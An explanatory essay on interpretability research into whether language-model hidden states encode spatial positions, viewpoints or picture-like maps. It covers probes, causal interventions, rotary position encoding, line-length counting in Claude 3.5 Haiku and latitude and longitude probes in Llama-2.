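# Whether transformer hidden states encode space and perspective without internal pictures

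## What it would mean for a hidden state to contain space, a viewpoint or a picture

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what text should come next. Such models, including those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can identify which of two cities lies farther north, give directions through a flat that exists only in the user's description, and work out what would be on a person's left after she turned round. They do this through arithmetic on lists of numbers, and nobody has shown that any of those lists works as a picture. Researchers have nonetheless found structures in them that resemble maps, layouts and viewpoints. The claim that a model "contains a map" can be nearly trivial or rather surprising, depending on what it means, and distinguishing these meanings requires a few technical concepts.

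### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, though OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Looking inside a model requires access to its internal numbers, so outside researchers mostly study models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, or small transformers they train themselves.

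A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. At this stage the vector resembles a static word vector, an older kind of representation in which each word has one fixed list of numbers, learned from which words occur together. The word "bank" has the same list in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The transformer then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises them using the surrounding text. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer.

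The revision works by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write one layer in two steps (they leave out a rescaling operation):

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector without access to the other tokens. Every component adds its output to the token's current vector, so a hidden state equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

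Attention heads move information from one token to another, and a layer has many of them in parallel. A head computes a short vector, the query, for the current token, and two more, a key and a value, for the current token and each earlier one. Text-generating models do not use later tokens, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. The head takes the dot product of the query and each key, multiplying them number by number and adding up the products, to get one score per token. It then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, averages the values using these weights, and adds the result to the current token's hidden state.

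A head's attention pattern is its table of weights for one text. For example, in the text "The cup is left of the plate. Left of the plate is the", some head may put a weight of 0.9 on "cup" in the row for the last token. The head then copies information about the cup to the position where the model predicts the next word.

### Three things called space

Any list of n numbers is a point in an n-dimensional space, and two lists can be close together or far apart. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses the term "state space" for the range of points that a layer's activity can occupy. Every hidden state lies in such a space because it is a list of numbers, as is a row of figures in a spreadsheet. This doesn't show whether the model encodes where anything is.

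A hidden state may or may not encode a given spatial fact about the world, such as that Oslo is north of Rome or that the sofa is left of the door, and finding out takes an experiment.

The word "space" also covers positions within the text, such as "Oslo" being the fifth token. A transformer needs these positions to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". They are easily mistaken for geographic positions. If the texts in an experiment list cities from west to east, a method that detects which city is mentioned later will appear to detect which is farther east.

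A toy example shows how a vector can hold a location. Let hidden states have only four numbers, and choose two directions, each itself a list of four:

east = (½, ½, ½, ½)

north = (½, −½, ½, −½)

We can store the position of a town 3 units east and 2 units north of some origin as 3 times the first list plus 2 times the second, which gives (2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5). The dot product with "east" is 1.25 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 0.25 = 3, the first coordinate. The dot product with "north" is 1.25 − 0.25 + 1.25 − 0.25 = 2, the second. Each dot product recovers its coordinate exactly because both directions have length one and are at right angles to each other.

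Now suppose the model also records that the town is a capital, as 4 units along a third direction, (½, ½, −½, −½). The vector becomes (4.5, 2.5, 0.5, −1.5). No entry equals 3 or 2, but the same two dot products give 3 and 2. The location is spread over all four numbers, which also encode that the town is a capital.

In real hidden states, nobody knows the directions in advance, the directions need not be at right angles, and a quantity may vary along a curve instead of a straight line. Barez and colleagues therefore allow for both straight directions and manifolds, which are curves or surfaces inside the space of hidden states along which a quantity such as a count or a date changes smoothly.

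### Viewpoints, sides and beliefs

"Perspective" is also ambiguous. In its spatial sense, it means where an observer stands and which way she faces. Suppose Anna faces north with a cup to her right. When she turns to face south, the cup is to her left but still east of her. "Left" and "right" are egocentric terms, which describe a thing relative to an observer or agent. "East" is allocentric, or independent of any observer, like "square D3" on a board. To follow Anna's turn, a model has to change the egocentric relation and keep the allocentric one the same.

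A program can record a disc in a board game as black, which is allocentric, or as belonging to the player whose turn it is. If it labels discs "mine" and "yours", every label flips when the turn passes, even though no disc has moved and no player has turned. This code is also egocentric, because it depends on an agent, but it contains no angles or distances, so it is not evidence that a model can rotate a scene.

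A hidden state could also encode what a particular character believes. If Anna leaves the room and someone moves her cup from the table to the cupboard, she still thinks it is on the table, wherever she stands and whichever way she faces. Psychologists use stories like this, called false-belief tasks, to test whether children understand that other people's beliefs can differ from the facts. To answer correctly both where the cup is and where Anna thinks it is, a model needs two records of its location, one of them tied to Anna. Both records could be labels ("table" and "cupboard") that encode no geometry.

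### Pictures, descriptions and vectors

A depictive representation has a picture-like format. Its parts stand for parts of the object, and the distances between them stand for distances in the object, as in a floor plan. A propositional representation has a description-like format and states relations, as in "the cup is left of the plate". Psychologists argued for decades over which of the two underlies human mental images. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) regards the dispute as largely settled in favour of pictures for most people.

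The four-number town fits neither definition. No entry in it stands for a part of the town, such as the northern half. Shuffling the four positions in the same way in the vector and the directions would leave every reading unchanged, whereas rearranging the parts of a floor plan would change what it shows. This suggests that a system built on text need not work with descriptions, although *A blind spot for large language models* (2023) judges ChatGPT likely to be at least mostly confined to descriptive representations, given its architecture.

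The vector is also not much like a sentence. "Oslo is north of Rome" has separate symbols for the two cities and for the relation between them. The vectors for two towns have no symbol for "north of", but subtracting one town's north reading from the other's shows which is farther north and by how much. This works for any pair of towns, whether or not anyone has ever stated the relation.

A vector can be closer to a depiction or to a proposition. A vector of 64 numbers, one for each square of a chessboard, would be close to a depiction if later layers treated the numbers for adjacent squares as adjacent. A vector with one slot for "cup", one for "left of" and one for "plate" would be close to a proposition. The format of a vector code is therefore a question for experiment, and the answer depends on both the numbers and what later layers do with them.

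### Decodable: what a probe can establish

The claim that a language model has a map of Europe inside it can be read in three ways, each of which needs its own evidence. The weakest reading is that latitude and longitude can be decoded from the hidden states. A stronger reading is that the relations among the hidden states for the cities match the relations among the cities themselves. The strongest is that the model uses this structure to produce its answers.

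The standard tool for testing the weakest claim is the probe, a simple, usually linear model trained to predict a property from hidden states. Researchers run the language model on many city names, collect the hidden states, fit the probe on some of the cities and test it on the rest. In the toy example, this means finding the lists "east" and "north" from a sample of towns. A property is decodable if the probe can predict it for items it was not trained on.

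A high score can mislead in several ways. One is that the probe is itself trained, and its success may come from that training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving every word a random label, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. The experiments used part-of-speech labels and ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did almost equally well on the real labels, but the neural network could have scored nearly as high by memorising.

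*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applied the idea to geography. It shuffled the target values among the items, retrained the probe ten times on the shuffled data, and reported what share of the resulting error the real probe removes. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), lists other baselines that researchers have used, such as a randomised copy of the model or static word vectors. The comparison with static word vectors matters a good deal for maps, because if a probe can recover a city's latitude from them just as well, the transformer's processing of context has added nothing to the result.

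A probe can pass a test with random labels and still rely on a real feature of the text that is merely correlated with the property. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B, but the likely cause was the wording of the tasks, not any spatial structure.

Position in the text can also vary with the property a probe is meant to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written-out chain of reasoning would rescue an answer if transplanted. Earlier states did so more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by telling early from late. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the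 real probes it examined this way outperformed their controls, so they had detected more than position.

Even with every control in place, a probe cannot show whether the language model uses the property it detects. Researchers train the probe after the model, and nothing in that training involves the model's answers, so the result is only a correlation, as Belinkov points out. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the situation to block letters thrown into a pond. Sufficiently good equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

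### Mirrored: when relations inside match relations outside

Decoding treats items one at a time, while the claim about mirroring concerns the whole arrangement. A probe could learn to name the country of every city even if the hidden states for French cities were no closer to those for Belgian cities than to those for Japanese ones. Philosophers call such mirroring a structural correspondence. Williams defines it as a pairing of internal states with outside things in which the states have the same pattern of relations as the things. The relations need not be of the same kind on both sides. A difference in activity can stand for a distance in kilometres, just as a difference in the height of a mercury column stands for a difference in temperature.

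The evidence for a map comes from comparing many relations at once, such as the distances between hidden states and the distances between cities. But distances between hidden states can also reflect properties other than location. In the toy example, a second town at 3 east and 5 north that is not a capital has the vector (4, −1, 4, −1). The two towns are 3 units apart on the map, but their vectors are 5 units apart, because the difference in capital status contributes 4 units at right angles to the map directions (3² + 4² = 5²). Measured along the two map directions alone, the distance is 3. A researcher who reports a map therefore has to say which directions it lies in, and if those directions were found by training a probe, the map has to hold for cities that were not in the training data.

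Williams warns that, with enough freedom in the pairing, almost any structure can be matched to almost any other. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea: neurons differ slightly in colour, and someone might find a pairing under which their shades match relations among objects in the owner's surroundings. The shades would still represent nothing, since no process in the brain responds to them. A match can also be a by-product, since hidden states may follow patterns in how people use place names, and these patterns may resemble geography.

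### Used: changing the state and watching the answer

To show that a model uses a structure, researchers change the structure and see what happens to the output. This is called causal intervention. The simplest version, ablation, removes a component or a direction. Another version, activation patching, replaces the activity of one with activity saved from a different run. In an example from Millière and Buckner, researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its internal activity. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but replace one component's activity with the saved version. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", the answer depends on information that component carries.

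One can also edit a state by hand. Adding 3 units of "north" to the capital's vector changes it from (4.5, 2.5, 0.5, −1.5) to (6, 1, 2, −3). The north reading rises from 2 to 5, while the east and capital readings stay at 3 and 4. If a model relies on the north direction, it should switch its answer from no to yes when asked whether this town lies north of another whose north reading is 4. Its answer about which town is the capital should not change.

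An edit has to change the output in a way that fits the content, since any large enough edit will change it somehow. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a street map of Toronto. The map plays a causal role both when someone navigates by it and when someone mops up spilled milk with it, but only the navigator uses what it shows about the streets. Williams adds that the model must get answers right because its internal arrangement resembles the one outside, and go wrong where the resemblance fails. Researchers call an internal structure a world model when it mirrors some part of the world and the system uses it to predict or act.

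Experiments have shown that a transformer doesn't always use the information that can be decoded from it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to complete strings of nested brackets. They could decode the depth of the nesting, the distance between two brackets within it, and which bracket had to close next. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. Removing the directions for depth had no effect on the harder versions of the task, and removing a few directions for distance had almost none.

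*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B. The team took a probe that predicts whether the model will answer "True" or "False" and split the hidden states into thousands of component directions. Removing components that the probe weighted heavily but that the model's answer was not especially sensitive to flipped about 6% of answers. Removing the same number of components that mattered to both the probe and the answer flipped between 13% and 27%, depending on how many were removed. This is a preprint about one probe in one model, and when the team chose the components on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 8.5% against 12.2% of answers flipped.

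A state can also affect a model's output even when a probe fails to read the relevant information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the states for the image patches that contained objects influenced the model's count, although a probe could barely read the total from them. In the last layers, a probe could easily read the total from the states for the same patches, but changing those states did not affect the count.

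A failed intervention does not show that a model does not use a direction. When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention computation, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes, so the model did use them after all. Barez and colleagues note that even a direction that reliably steers a model may be only one of several structures that carry the same concept, and that an intervention that works on one task may fail on another. Yetman expects a map of Toronto to help its owner get from any point in the city to any other. By that standard, a direction that changes a model's answers to "which city is farther north?" but not its answers about distances or routes would support only a claim about comparing latitudes.

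## How attention tracks position within the text

An attention head compares a query with a key by taking their dot product, which doesn't take word order into account. In the first layer, a full stop after "dog bites man" would collect the same mixture of values as a full stop after "man bites dog". Transformers therefore usually have a separate code for position, as Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *LeRoPE* (2026). The 2017 transformer added a fixed pattern of waves, different for every position, to each token's starting vector. Later models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 learned one vector per position instead. The most popular method today is rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021).

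Even without a positional code, a transformer would have some information about order, because each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. A proof shows that a transformer could in principle compute positions from this restriction alone, but Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, doubt that the proof matters much in practice.

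### Rotating queries and keys

Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The head then takes the dot product of the turned query and key. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so turning both by the same amount doesn't change it.

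Take a single pair that turns 20° per token. Let the query be (2, 0) and the key (3, 0), so that both point the same way before turning. With the query at position 12 and the key at position 9, we get:

query, turned by 240°: (−1, −1.732)

key, turned by 180°: (−3, 0)

score: 3 + 0 = 3

Now move both tokens 100 places further on, to positions 112 and 109. The query turns by 2,240°, which is six full turns and 80°, and the key by 2,180°, which is six full turns and 20°:

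query: (0.347, 1.970)

key: (2.819, 1.026)

score: 0.98 + 2.02 = 3

The arrows point in new directions, but the angle between them is still 60°, whose cosine is ½, and 2 × 3 × ½ = 3. If the key were at position 8 instead of 9, the angle would be 80° and the score would drop to about 1.04. In general, if R_s stands for the rotation at position s, then

(R_s q) · (R_t k) = q · R_(t−s) k

The two positions appear on the right-hand side only as a difference. The score also depends on content, because the words and their context determine each arrow's length and its direction before it turns.

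A single pair isn't enough to identify an offset. A pair that turns 20° per token completes a full turn every 18 tokens, so a key 3 tokens back gets the same score as an identical key 21 tokens back. A head therefore has many pairs that turn at different speeds. If each query has d numbers, pair m (counting from zero) turns by b^(−2m/d) radians per token, where b is typically 10,000. The fastest pair turns by one radian, or about 57°, per token, and the slowest needs tens of thousands of tokens for one full turn.

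Barbero and colleagues studied how Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, uses these speeds. Some of its heads attend almost entirely to the previous token, and they use the fast pairs to do it. Suppose all keys are the same arrow before rotation, and the query is that arrow turned back by one step. After rotation, the query at any position points the same way as the key one position earlier. With the lengths from the example, the previous token scores 6. Its two neighbours each score 5.64 if the pair turns 20° per token, but 3.24 if it turns 57°. A head exponentiates its scores before scaling them to sum to one, so the previous token gets 1.4 times the weight of each neighbour in the slow case and about 16 times in the fast one.

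The slow pairs hardly turn within an ordinary text, so a match between query and key in these pairs counts for about the same at any distance. Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma uses them to match content. Results from Karypis and colleagues fit this idea. They let the rotation speeds change during training, in models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and the speeds of the slow pairs fell almost to zero. One other pair came to carry most of the information about position, and it lowered the scores of distant tokens.

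Barbero and colleagues show that rotary encoding does not by itself make attention scores fade with distance, contrary to what Su and colleagues had claimed. With random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance, and for any query and any offset there is a key that makes the score peak at that offset. A model can still learn to favour nearby tokens.

*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys but not the values. Position therefore affects where a head attends, but the encoding doesn't write "position 12" into any hidden state. It also measures distance in tokens, which vary in length. A model that needs another kind of position, such as the number of characters in a line, has to compute it.

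### Counting towards the edge of a line

Emails, source code and scanned court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks. A person writing by hand can see when she is running out of room, but a transformer receives only a list of integers, one per token, which don't specify how many characters a token has or where the edge of the page is.

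In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, worked out much of how the model tracks its position in a line of text. Their main example is a passage with lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters and fits. To get both cases right, the model must estimate the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the next word. The team also rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

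The model begins with the lengths of individual tokens, which probes can read from the tokens' starting vectors. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a character count, in a way closer to estimation than addition. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends only to the last line break. It then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. One head attends only to the line break for about four tokens, during which it adds a vector that represents 5 to 20 characters. Once it no longer attends to the line break at all, it adds a vector for about 40 characters, or roughly eight tokens of five characters each, and corrects this downwards if the recent tokens are short and upwards if they are long. Other heads shift away from the line break earlier or later. Together, five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count,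 and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

After the second layer, a linear probe recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The team averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the 150 averages form a manifold, a twisting curve somewhat like a helix. Six directions capture 95% of the variation among these points, so the model does not simply store the count as a single number along one direction. Different features are active on different stretches of the curve, and the team compares these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

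The hidden states of line breaks represent line width along a similar curve, and each one encodes the length of the line it ends. To compute how much room is left, the model has to compare the count at the current token with the width at an earlier line break. Attention heads that the team calls boundary heads make this comparison by "twisting" one curve relative to the other.

In a simplified version, a count of n characters points in the direction 2n°, and so does a width of n characters. A count of 42 lies at 84° and a width of 50 at 100°, so a head that rotates every count by 16° lines them up. It would do the same for a count of 72 and a width of 80. Such a head gives the line break the most weight when about eight characters are left, whatever the width. Rotary encoding also picks out a particular difference by rotating vectors before taking a dot product, but here the model has learned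 the rotation and applies it to a count it has computed.

This wouldn't work if count and width were single numbers, because their dot product would be ordinary multiplication. The result would be larger for 49 × 50 than for 42 × 50, so it wouldn't peak at a gap of eight.

In Haiku, the directions for counts and widths hardly line up before a boundary head acts on them. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, reaches at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key weights transform them, their similarity comes close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A random head from the same layer produced almost no such pattern. A single boundary head's output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but the model has several boundary heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes the whole range.

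The last step compares the room left on the line with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the model, these two estimates lie in directions almost at right angles to each other, so adding them preserves both, like the coordinates of a point on a graph. With eight characters left, a nine-character word gives the point (8, 9) and a four-character word gives (8, 4). A straight diagonal line separates the points where the word fits from those where it doesn't, so a weighted sum of the two estimates is enough to tell them apart. If both estimates lay along the same direction, adding them would give 17 for a nine-character word with eight characters left and also for an eight-character word with nine left, although only the second word fits.

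The team calculated such a boundary from averaged hidden states and tested it on real text. Given one place where the line should end and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors come from the model's predictions of the next word. The team also thinks it missed part of the mechanism, since many words consist of more than one token.

### Changing the count

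To test whether the model uses the count, the team deleted the directions that hold it from one early layer and, for comparison, deleted the same number of random directions. Deleting the count made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Deleting the directions that hold the number of characters remaining had the same selective effect.

A finer test changed the count instead of removing it. At the last two tokens of the aluminum passage, in three neighbouring early layers, the team subtracted the average vector for the true count of 42 and added the average vector for a different count. Changing only the six directions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Editing the estimate of the characters left also shifted the prediction. In both tests, the output changed in a way consistent with the edit. However, the team made the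 finer edits on only one passage, and the study does not establish how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width.

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for text that would disrupt the count. In files that record changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks a place where a line count could sensibly start. Some heads that usually attend from one line break to the previous one attend to "@@" in such files. The team inserted the string into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the lines. The heads then attended partly to "@@", which disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, originally given a probability of 0.79. The team calls such strings visual illusions.

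They also tried 180 other two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the most likely next token. The few that did much more damage came mostly from code, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to do more damage. These strings may have made the passage look less like ordinary prose with fixed-width lines, but another test makes this less likely to be the full explanation. When the model had to say which of two pieces of text was shorter, inserting "@@" in one of them could change its answer. But if the text after the "@@" was still longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative, which is consistent with counting from the "@@" onwards.

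The team began with probes and patching but made little progress. They later realised that they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They made more progress using a method that splits hidden states into many features without their having to specify what to look for.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for the same structure in models that anyone can download, using 1,000 documents with lines of up to 150 characters. The GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20% of the line breaks, and the Gemma-2 models 71% to 78%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the small model Pythia-410m reached 64% and the much larger GPT-2-XL 20%. T-Tech suspects that exposure to formatted text during training matters more. Probes recovered position in the line with an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B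 and 0.36 in GPT-2. The models that predicted line breaks better had helix-like curves similar to Haiku's, usually in somewhat later layers.

This suggests that the curve isn't peculiar to Anthropic's model. However, the replication contains no interventions. It also uses only one line width, so the number of characters so far and the number left always add up to 150, and a probe that predicts one also predicts the other.

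### Is counting a way of perceiving?

Gurnee and colleagues write that language models can "perceive visual properties of text", and they describe the beginning of the model as responsible for seeing the input. There is a case for this wording. The input doesn't include the length of a line, so the early layers have to estimate it. The estimate is typically off by about five characters, later layers depend on it, and a misleading cue can distort it. Much the same is true of an animal's estimate of its distance from a wall.

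Still, the mechanism doesn't involve seeing a page. In a font where all characters are equally wide, a line's width is proportional to its number of characters, so counting and looking give the same answer. They don't in the font of a printed book, where "mammoth" is visibly much wider than "illicit" although both have seven letters. The paper mentions that a model could try to infer such a font and estimate widths in pixels, which would also be a sum, but with a different number for each letter.

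Someone who sees a page can also see, in the same look, which word stands directly above "called". Haiku's estimate of the characters left doesn't provide this. To find the word above, a model would need a separate computation that matches the current count with the same count in the previous line. Plain-text tables do require something like this, and the team found features in Haiku that track the row number and others that track the column number. These look like two more counts, although the evidence comes from features and probes, not interventions.

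A touch typist with her eyes shut could keep to 50 characters a line by counting keystrokes. She would know where the margin was, but we wouldn't normally say that she perceived it. Haiku is more like her than like someone watching the paper, though its count is approximate and hers may be exact. The "illusions" fit this comparison, since an unexpected "@@" leads the model to count from the wrong place, as an interruption might lead the typist to start again from one. The team claims no direct analogy with human visual illusions, only that in both cases a learned expectation about context can distort an estimate. "Estimates the length of the line" describes everything the experiments found, while "perceives" suggests a visual experience, or at least a visual format, for which they provide no evidence.

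### What an attention pattern can show

Researchers often plot attention patterns as heat maps, where the rows and columns are tokens and the distances between them are distances in the text. If a prompt mentions a cup and then, 40 tokens later, the plate beside it, the two are 40 columns apart, however close they are in the room. These plots, and the common description of a head as "looking at" a word, can also be misread as evidence of an internal picture.

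The heads in Haiku also show that attention weights reveal little about what a head does. Suppose a head puts nearly all its weight on the last line break. If it is a counting head, the line has only just begun, and the head adds a vector for a small number of characters. If it is a boundary head, the line is nearly full, and the head adds a vector that indicates the approaching edge. The weights could be identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing which value the head copies from the line break, and the attention pattern doesn't include that.

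The label on the column can also mislead, because the hidden state at a token can encode more than the token itself. By the layer where a boundary head attends to a line break, the hidden state there also encodes how long the line was, and the head needs this number. Similarly, a head that attends to the word "cup" in a description of a room may pick up information about the table the cup stands on, if an earlier layer has moved that information there.

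A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token whose value is (0.1, 0) and 0.1 on a token whose value is (0, 5), the first contributes (0.09, 0) and the second (0, 0.5), so the token with the smaller weight has more than five times the effect. Gurnee and colleagues use an extreme case in their simplified model of a counting head, where the value at the line break is zero. Weight on the line break then adds nothing to the output and only reduces the weight left for other tokens.

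Researchers have debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions since before today's large models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often didn't correlate with other measures of how much each word mattered, and that very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator". *Attention is not not Explanation* objected that the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022). That reply shows that learned weights aren't arbitrary, but not that they reveal what a model has computed.

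Attention patterns are useful for narrower questions. A stripe just below the main diagonal shows that a head attends to the previous token, whatever the words are. A weight close to zero usually means the head took little directly from that token, although the same information may have come through another head or through a token in between. To find out whether a link matters, researchers have to block it or change what passes through it, as Sharma and colleagues did with brackets. Without such a test, they can't tell whether a head that attends to "cup" when a model completes "Left of the plate is the" is retrieving a location or copying the word that came before "is left of the plate" earlier in the prompt.

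## Maps of real places recovered from hidden states

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's open Llama-2 models. Earlier researchers had recovered rough coordinates from word statistics, but only for a few hundred well-known cities and with fairly weak correlations.

The new experiment used 39,585 places from around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, each with its latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark left out places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, since a model may never have learned about them. Two further collections covered 29,997 places in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The researchers ran each name through the model and saved the hidden state at its last token, because the model has not processed the whole name before then. They also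 changed names like "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not name the state.

The probe was a ridge regression. Let A be a table with one row per place, containing that place's hidden state, and let Y be the table of true latitudes and longitudes. The probe is a table of weights, W, with one column for latitude and one for longitude, and its predictions are AW. In the four-number example of the town, the two columns would be the lists "north" and "east". Ridge regression chooses the W that minimises

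‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and this W has an exact formula:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix. The λ term penalises large weights. A hidden state in the largest model has 8,192 numbers, so without the penalty the probe could fit many chance patterns in the places it was trained on.

The table below gives R² for places outside the probe's training data, measured 60% of the way through each model. The scores in brackets come from a small neural network that Gurnee and Tegmark used as a probe instead of the linear one.

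| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 (0.897) | 0.799 (0.819) | 0.219 (0.204) |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 (0.916) | 0.825 (0.824) | 0.237 (0.230) |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 (0.926) | 0.864 (0.869) | 0.359 (0.312) |

The neural network can fit curved relationships, but it raised scores by at most 0.02 and sometimes lowered them, so the coordinates seem to lie along nearly straight directions. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and they were higher for larger models. Pythia, a family of smaller models, scored much lower than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this to Pythia's training on 300 billion tokens of text, compared with two trillion for Llama-2. New York scored worst, as they had expected, because most of its schools, churches and bridges are obscure.

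Adding the question "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a place's name barely changed the scores for the 70B Llama-2 model, while adding ten random tokens lowered them. So Llama-2 seems to compute a place's location as it processes the name, whether or not the prompt asks for it.

### Country labels can imitate a map

A high R² does not require the model to have any coordinates. Suppose that its hidden states contain only one yes-or-no feature per country, equal to 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe could then learn to weight each feature by the average latitude of the country's cities. For the eight cities below, with southern latitudes negative, it would compute

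latitude = 47 × France + 38.5 × Japan − 2.5 × Kenya − 41.5 × New Zealand

| City | True latitude | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lille | 51 | 47 |
| Marseille | 43 | 47 |
| Sapporo | 43 | 38.5 |
| Fukuoka | 34 | 38.5 |
| Nairobi | −1 | −2.5 |
| Mombasa | −4 | −2.5 |
| Auckland | −37 | −41.5 |
| Dunedin | −46 | −41.5 |

If a model's hidden states encoded only which country each city is in, a probe's latitude readings would still have an R² of 0.99, because most of the variation in latitude is between countries. The readings would be wrong by 3.6° on average, or about 400 kilometres. They would give Lille and Marseille the same position, and they would put Marseille 8.5° north of Sapporo, although Marseille and Sapporo are at the same latitude. The map would come entirely from the data researchers used to train the probe.

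Gurnee and Tegmark raise this problem and tested for it by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. If that data includes no French cities, the France feature is always 0 during training, so the probe never learns a weight for it and later puts every French city at the same default point. But if the hidden states contain real coordinates, the directions learned from other countries should work for France too.

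Proximity error is the score for this test. For Lyon, it is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted position is. A perfect map scores 0 and random placement scores 0.5. In the 70B model, the average error was 0.071 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country, and 0.164 when it had not. Leaving out whole American states raised the error from 0.121 to 0.188. Leaving out whole New York boroughs raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance.

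When a country was left out of its training data, the probe generally put it in the right direction relative to the rest of the world, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. Labels for larger regions would also help the probe place a missing country. From Spain and Germany, it could learn a weight for "in Europe", which would put France somewhere near them. Country labels alone can't explain the United States result, because all the places are in one country and the probe still reached 0.864. If labels are responsible, there must be many of them, at several scales.

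Cities and lakes largely share the same latitude directions, rather than having separate ones that the probe adds together. Leaving out a whole type of place raised the 70B model's error only from 0.113 to 0.147.

### Removing neurons and moving cities

To find out whether Llama-2 uses these directions, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons that do. A neuron in an MLP takes the dot product of its input weights with the hidden state and, depending on the result, adds a multiple of its output weights to the hidden state. They found "space neurons", whose weights point in much the same direction as the probe's and whose activity tracks the locations of places of all types. These neurons are better evidence than a probe's score that the model uses the directions, because nobody trained them on coordinates, so something in predicting text must have favoured them.

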